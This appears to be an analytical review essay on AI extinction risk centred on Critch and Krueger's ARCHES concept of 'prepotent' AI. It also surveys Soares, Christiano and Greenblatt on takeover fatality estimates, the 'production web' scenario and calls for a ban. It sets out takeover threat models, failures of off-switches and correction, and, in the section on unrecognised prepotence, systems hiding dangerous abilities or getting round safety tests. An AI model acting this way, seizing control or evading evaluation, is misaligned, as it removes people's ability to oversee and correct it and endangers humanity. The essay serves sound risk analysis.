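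Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid the damage. The robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, or the person can regularly switch it off or give it a new objective. Regular correction works only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. People can no longer switch off a prepotent system, though they may still be able to change its objective.

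Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that an objective can include everything people care about and still lead to very bad outcomes if it weighs those things against each other differently from how people do. In their example, a restaurant's AI has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They emphasise that they have shown only that harmful objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate that likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over objectives. Assuming that training favours simple objectives wouldn't be enough, because how simple an objective is depends on the language used to describe it, just as the answer for the gas depends on the scale.

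These results also assume that the system pursues an objective, an assumption Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses similar results to argue that strongly optimising an imperfect goal leads to a loss of control, provided that capable agents tend to seek power and resources, whereas Critch and Krueger start from the point where control is already lost.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

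A system with goals might also keep people alive on purpose, which a virus cannot do. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy, or harvest the Sun's output and leave the Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to stop people from building another superintelligence that might compete with it.

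Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Soares's post that killing humanity would gain a powerful AI perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. So even a slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the benefit of killing them. By his estimate, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment and many other causes.

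Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had something like a 50% chance of killing billions. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AI systems, in which a side that delayed by a few days could lose a large share of everything. He also found it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate than that an AI would enclose the Sun. Critch and Krueger describe similar by-products. Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that does not care about people at all. He had already written in the post that making an AI care even slightly would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

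Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates the death toll if misaligned AIs seized power in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He would expect about half of all living people to die, and he puts the probability of extinction at about 25%, including 15% from industrial expansion. He agrees that the expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it, but he thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight one. They might have acquired it in training, or they might expect something in return from aliens or other powerful beings who cared about humans.

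Greenblatt thus accepts much of the fragility argument but suspects that something would steer the outcome towards human survival. An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house them in a shelter. He says such a slight motive would fail if the AI were too impatient to accept a delay, if AIs were locked in an industrial race, or if the AI never got around to such a minor priority.

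One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that the AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that if training had worked well enough to make AIs value actual people, it would probably have prevented the takeover too. With Greenblatt's other assumptions unchanged, that lower figure would make extinction the likely result. Nobody can measure the true figure. Even a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach is an enormous amount, so an AI that slightly preferred people to live might still prefer to use those resources for something else.

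Sparing people would take few resources, but that matters only to a system that can take it into account. Machines that spread like a virus do not consider the resources their actions require. In a market of competing automated companies, any company that spent money to protect people could fall behind those that did not.

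## Whether prepotent AI should be built at all

The fragility argument is compatible with either making prepotent AI safe before deploying it or never building it. As Critch and Krueger condense it, the argument supports only the first option, since they say that coordinated safety effort would lower the risk. Someone could accept every step and still hope for an unstoppable AI that takes good care of people.

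Critch and Krueger write that if the whole AI research community took up the problem of preserving human existence, people might eventually be able to give up control of the Earth to prepotent AI and still survive. They mention that humanity could instead agree never to build prepotent AI, but they set this option aside because their question is how likely people are to survive if someone does deploy it.

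In other passages they lean towards never building it. They say that developing any of the capabilities that could make an AI prepotent would mean facing a "considerable and highly objectionable risk". They also ask whether prepotent AI could ever run indefinitely as safely as a very reliable human organisation. They say that attempting this seems an unnecessary risk from many perspectives, and ask why people should not instead build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent, but they do not develop the suggestion.

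Critch was blunter when discussing the report on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes him as saying that human frailty implies "don't make prepotent AI". If people lose control of the "knobs", he said, the knobs may end up in the wrong position. He therefore separates controlling an AI from aligning it. A powerful system could be aligned but out of control if it looked after people without letting them control it, while a badly designed machine with a working off switch is misaligned but under control.

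People can correct a bad setting on a machine they control. A prepotent AI would need the right settings from the moment people could no longer change them, and would have to keep adjusting them correctly as conditions changed. This slightly overstates the loss of control, because people may still be able to steer a prepotent technology they cannot stop. In the same podcast, Critch also opposed building an unstoppable AI to protect humanity, since a mistake in its design would kill everyone. He would rather people kept control of every system they deploy.

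### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

What safety efforts can achieve is partly an empirical question, and Critch and Krueger look to two lines of research on hazardous technology. The first is Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow predicted catastrophic failures in hazardous systems that are complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not foresee. Tight coupling means that a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they arise from the system's structure, even if nobody makes an unusual mistake. He later concluded, however, that the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl accident involved serious management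 failures and were not inevitable.

Other researchers studied organisations that run very hazardous systems at high capacity and rarely have a serious failure. These were two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system, several nuclear power plants, some electricity providers and a large fire department in California. The researchers used these cases to develop recommendations for other organisations. Critch and Krueger hope that someone will eventually develop quantitative versions of similar principles for powerful AI.

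Decades without an accident do not rule out one later. Laplace's rule of succession, which Critch and Krueger apply to natural extinction, gives a rough idea of how much a clean record proves. After *n* years without a catastrophe, the chance of getting through the next *m* years without one is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Judged only by the length of its record, an organisation that has gone 50 years without a catastrophe would have about a 2% chance of one in the next year, and a 66% chance of at least one in the next century. This estimate is too pessimistic for a well-run organisation because it ignores all other evidence. If a hundred similar organisations had each gone 50 years without a catastrophe, their combined record would lower each one's chance over the next century to about 2%. But the developers of the first prepotent technology would have no such record.

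The organisations in these studies can also stop what they are doing. A carrier's crew can suspend flights, and a reactor's operators can shut it down. Nobody could stop a prepotent technology. The research on reliability therefore applies better to hazardous AI that people can switch off than to prepotent AI.

### Whether the alternative is safer

A forum commenter objected that ARCHES gives many reasons to think prepotent AI is dangerous but no argument that it is more dangerous than AI that people can stop. Stoppable AI may be easier to turn into a weapon or to train on a single crude goal. People may also use it more rashly, because the consequences are less obviously permanent.

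The commenter is right that the comparison is missing. It requires knowing how dangerous the world would be without prepotent AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful developers could reduce the chance of extinction from prepotent AI to 20%, and that a successful system would remove every other threat to the species. Without prepotent AI, the accumulated risk of extinction would reach 20% after about 22 centuries if the risk were 1% per century, or after just over two centuries if it were 10%.

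Another advantage of waiting is that people can use the time for safety research and still deploy prepotent AI later, whereas they cannot reverse a deployment. This advantage is smaller if someone less careful is likely to deploy a system in the meantime.

The same commenter argued that a treaty making prepotent AI impossible everywhere would itself be prepotent, so the idea of avoiding prepotence might not make sense. But under the definition in ARCHES, a ban enforced by human inspectors, courts and armies would not be prepotent, because it would end if everyone agreed to end it. Governments might find it politically impossible to repeal, but that would not make it unstoppable as ARCHES defines the term. A ban enforced by AI that nobody could switch off would satisfy the unstoppability clause, and it might also satisfy the impact clause if it policed industry all over the world.

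The objection still has some force, because a ban that people can end may not last. A permanent guarantee would need an enforcer that could maintain the ban even after people stopped agreeing to it, and such an enforcer could itself be prepotent.

Critch and Krueger describe a possible middle course called existential safety systems. These are organisations of people, automated tools or both, meant mainly to protect the public from extinction-scale dangers. One might monitor where people are becoming able to build destructive technology, or predict conflicts between states, companies or AI systems, and then warn human authorities, who would decide what to do. Another might help issue shutdown commands to powerful machines. Such systems could help enforce a ban without being prepotent, as long as people could close them down. Critch and Krueger also warn that someone could misuse the systems'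 power, and they expect strong pressure to share control among many countries. If the countries could not agree on how to share it, the system might never be built.

### When nobody decides to build it

A decision not to build prepotent AI restrains only people who know they are building it, but Critch and Krueger apply the fragility argument mainly to cases where nobody knows that the AI being built is prepotent.

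When AI development is uncoordinated, no single team is responsible for the result. For example, one group's system could become prepotent by learning from another group's published algorithm. Some members of both groups might foresee the danger and carry on, because each group benefits from its own product. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon. They warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution", meaning algorithms and hardware that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. To prevent this, people would need trustworthy assessments of what the publicly available components could do together. Banning finished prepotent systems would not be enough, because the last step toward one might be as small as the release of a single algorithm.

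A single team can also fail to recognise prepotence. Its system may become prepotent after release without the developers noticing, because they don't monitor how it interacts with the world or don't understand what they observe. Or the system may already be prepotent before release, and the developers either don't test for it or test badly. Testing can even make the problem worse, because developers who discard every system that shows dangerous abilities may keep systems whose dangerous abilities are hidden. This can happen without any system intending it, although a system that could reason about people might also learn to get round the tests. Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous theory of how to recognise prepotence, which people would need both to enforce a ban on prepotent AI and to make it safe.

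The third case is the machine economy, in which autonomous companies no longer need anything humans can offer in trade. According to the fragility argument, this prepotent economy would by default lead to human extinction, because its waste or its consumption of resources would be hazardous to humans. Critch and Krueger allow one exception. The leading companies might coordinate to provide, or at least permit, something like welfare and environmental protection for humans, for reasons unrelated to what humans produce, but Critch and Krueger do not suggest what those reasons would be. They propose preventing this situation by keeping humans, and AI systems aligned with humans, economically relevant.

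### Whether existing institutions would prevent it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised both the report and the podcast in 2020, found the concern about many interacting systems reasonably compelling. He considered it about as important as the danger from AI that does not try to do what its users want. He had estimated a 10% chance that the danger from such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. Critch thought that extinction was far more likely to come from interactions among many people and systems. Shah was less convinced because governments, regulators and national security agencies already work to prevent such problems, especially those that could cause extinction. He thought humanity had solved them in the past through regulation, without much technical research.

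Krueger replied and disagreed with Critch on a different point. Critch expected commercial incentives to solve the problem of aligning a single system with a single user, because companies cannot sell a powerful product that doesn't do what the buyer wants. Krueger did not think they would solve it well enough or soon enough. Shah agreed and said his 10% came from the possibility that they wouldn't.

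Krueger and Shah differed over whether institutions could keep up with rapid technological progress. Krueger asked Shah to imagine that everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. (ARCHES uses a milder version, in which half of humanity can think a thousand times faster ten years from now.) Shah roughly accepted Krueger's prediction about the overnight jump but did not find it persuasive, since nearly all his reasons for optimism assumed no such jump would occur. He noted that American institutions supply water and electricity, teach children to read and have avoided nuclear war. Krueger said that institutions were failing on climate change, and Shah accepted this as a point against his view, though probably a weaker one than Krueger thought.

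Climate change is slow enough that people can still influence it after decades of delay. If an autonomous economy grew as slowly, regulators would have many chances to intervene before it became unstoppable, but they might have none if a team released a system without recognising that it was prepotent. Shah's objection is therefore stronger against the machine economy than against unrecognised prepotence.

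### The authors' later work

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch described a step missing from ARCHES, which is how people who had lost their economic power might also lose the power to stop the machines by force. In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They switch to digital currencies because human banks are too slow, so regulators lose track of what they do. Competition law does not help, because it is based on harm to consumers and the companies sell cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies must stop, their facilities are too well defended, and too essential to people's basic needs,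 for anyone to shut them down.

In one variant, governments could shut down the production web's companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. At that stage the production web is not yet prepotent, because some humans are still on its side. It becomes prepotent once even a united humanity would lose to it.

Critch's main addition is the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person soon rejoins them. In the production web, managers may lose their jobs before or after engineers, and banks may disappear or automate themselves, but competition leads to the same outcome. Aligning or closing a single company would therefore not be enough, and Critch suggests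 also reducing the competitive pressure to produce. In the fastest version of his scenario, factories build more factories, each adding five a day until it uses up its resources.

All versions of the production web scenario rely on human fragility, because they end with the gradual loss of resources that humans need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen. Critch states this ending in one sentence without arguing for it, even though a growing industry might gain nothing from the loss of oxygen.

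One critic argued that a company aligned with its shareholders could automate as fully and produce as efficiently as its rivals, and asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* summarises podcast remarks by Critch about pollution that suggest an answer. Nobody wants everyone to pollute, but each person gains from driving or flying, while the pollution harms everybody. Aligned companies could harm everyone in the same way. Their shareholders would still have a strong reason to agree on limits once they saw the danger, so the disagreement is largely about whether they could do so in time.

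*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote, argues that existing trends and incentives could slowly erode people's influence over the main systems of society, without any single transformative advance in AI. Preventing this would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much new research. The central claim does not depend on human fragility, since people can permanently lose their influence on a planet that remains livable. Only the further claim that they would then die out needs the fragility argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. If the upheaval also disrupted the industries that AI depends on, progress might stall while people could still reverse the change.

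Critch returned to the subject in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He expects humans to die out through "industrial dehumanization" after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He thinks this will happen because "a significant but increasingly powerful fraction of humans" will accept it. He now puts more emphasis on what people permit than on what machines do. An economy that powerful people choose to keep running may never be prepotent, because humanity could stop it if everyone agreed. Critch proposes strengthening industries that specifically care for humans, such as health care, so that businesses have a financial interest in policies that keep people alive.

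A commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* doubted that a gradual loss of livable conditions would be what causes human extinction. In most of the commenter's models, technology advanced enough to threaten extinction within a decade would also give attackers a large advantage over defenders. Even if people had nominally solved the problem of controlling AI, someone could then kill everyone, by accident or on purpose, before the gradual loss had time to matter.

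Critch has also warned that technical work on alignment and safety does not automatically help humanity, because the result depends on who applies it and how. This weakens the advice to make prepotent AI safe first, at least where "safe" means only that a system does what its owner wants. In a later interview, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch on How AI Learns from Culture (and Why It Matters)*, he says the most important question about AGI is what people will do with it. He also thinks an advanced intelligence would probably find killing humans "mean". If he is right, such a system would have some tendency to preserve humans even without a deliberate effort to protect them, but this is no reassurance about mindless replicators or competitive markets. On his website, Critch still gives the neglect of extreme risks as his reason for working on them and for co-writing ARCHES.

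### The position in 2026

In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) writes that AI could surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years, and that extinction could be more likely than not unless people change course. He calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, arguing that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This goes well beyond the question in ARCHES of whether to build non-prepotent AI instead. The ban would also rule out many systems that people could stop, but nobody would need to identify in advance which ones they could not.

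Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that in September the heads of leading AI companies called for a milder measure, a slowdown, around the time that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction.

People might also give up control willingly. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, has become entangled with the AI industry and is too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Under the definition of prepotence, how much power people hand over matters less than whether they can take it back. A government that followed an AI's advice on every question would not have deployed prepotent AI if it could still stop doing so.
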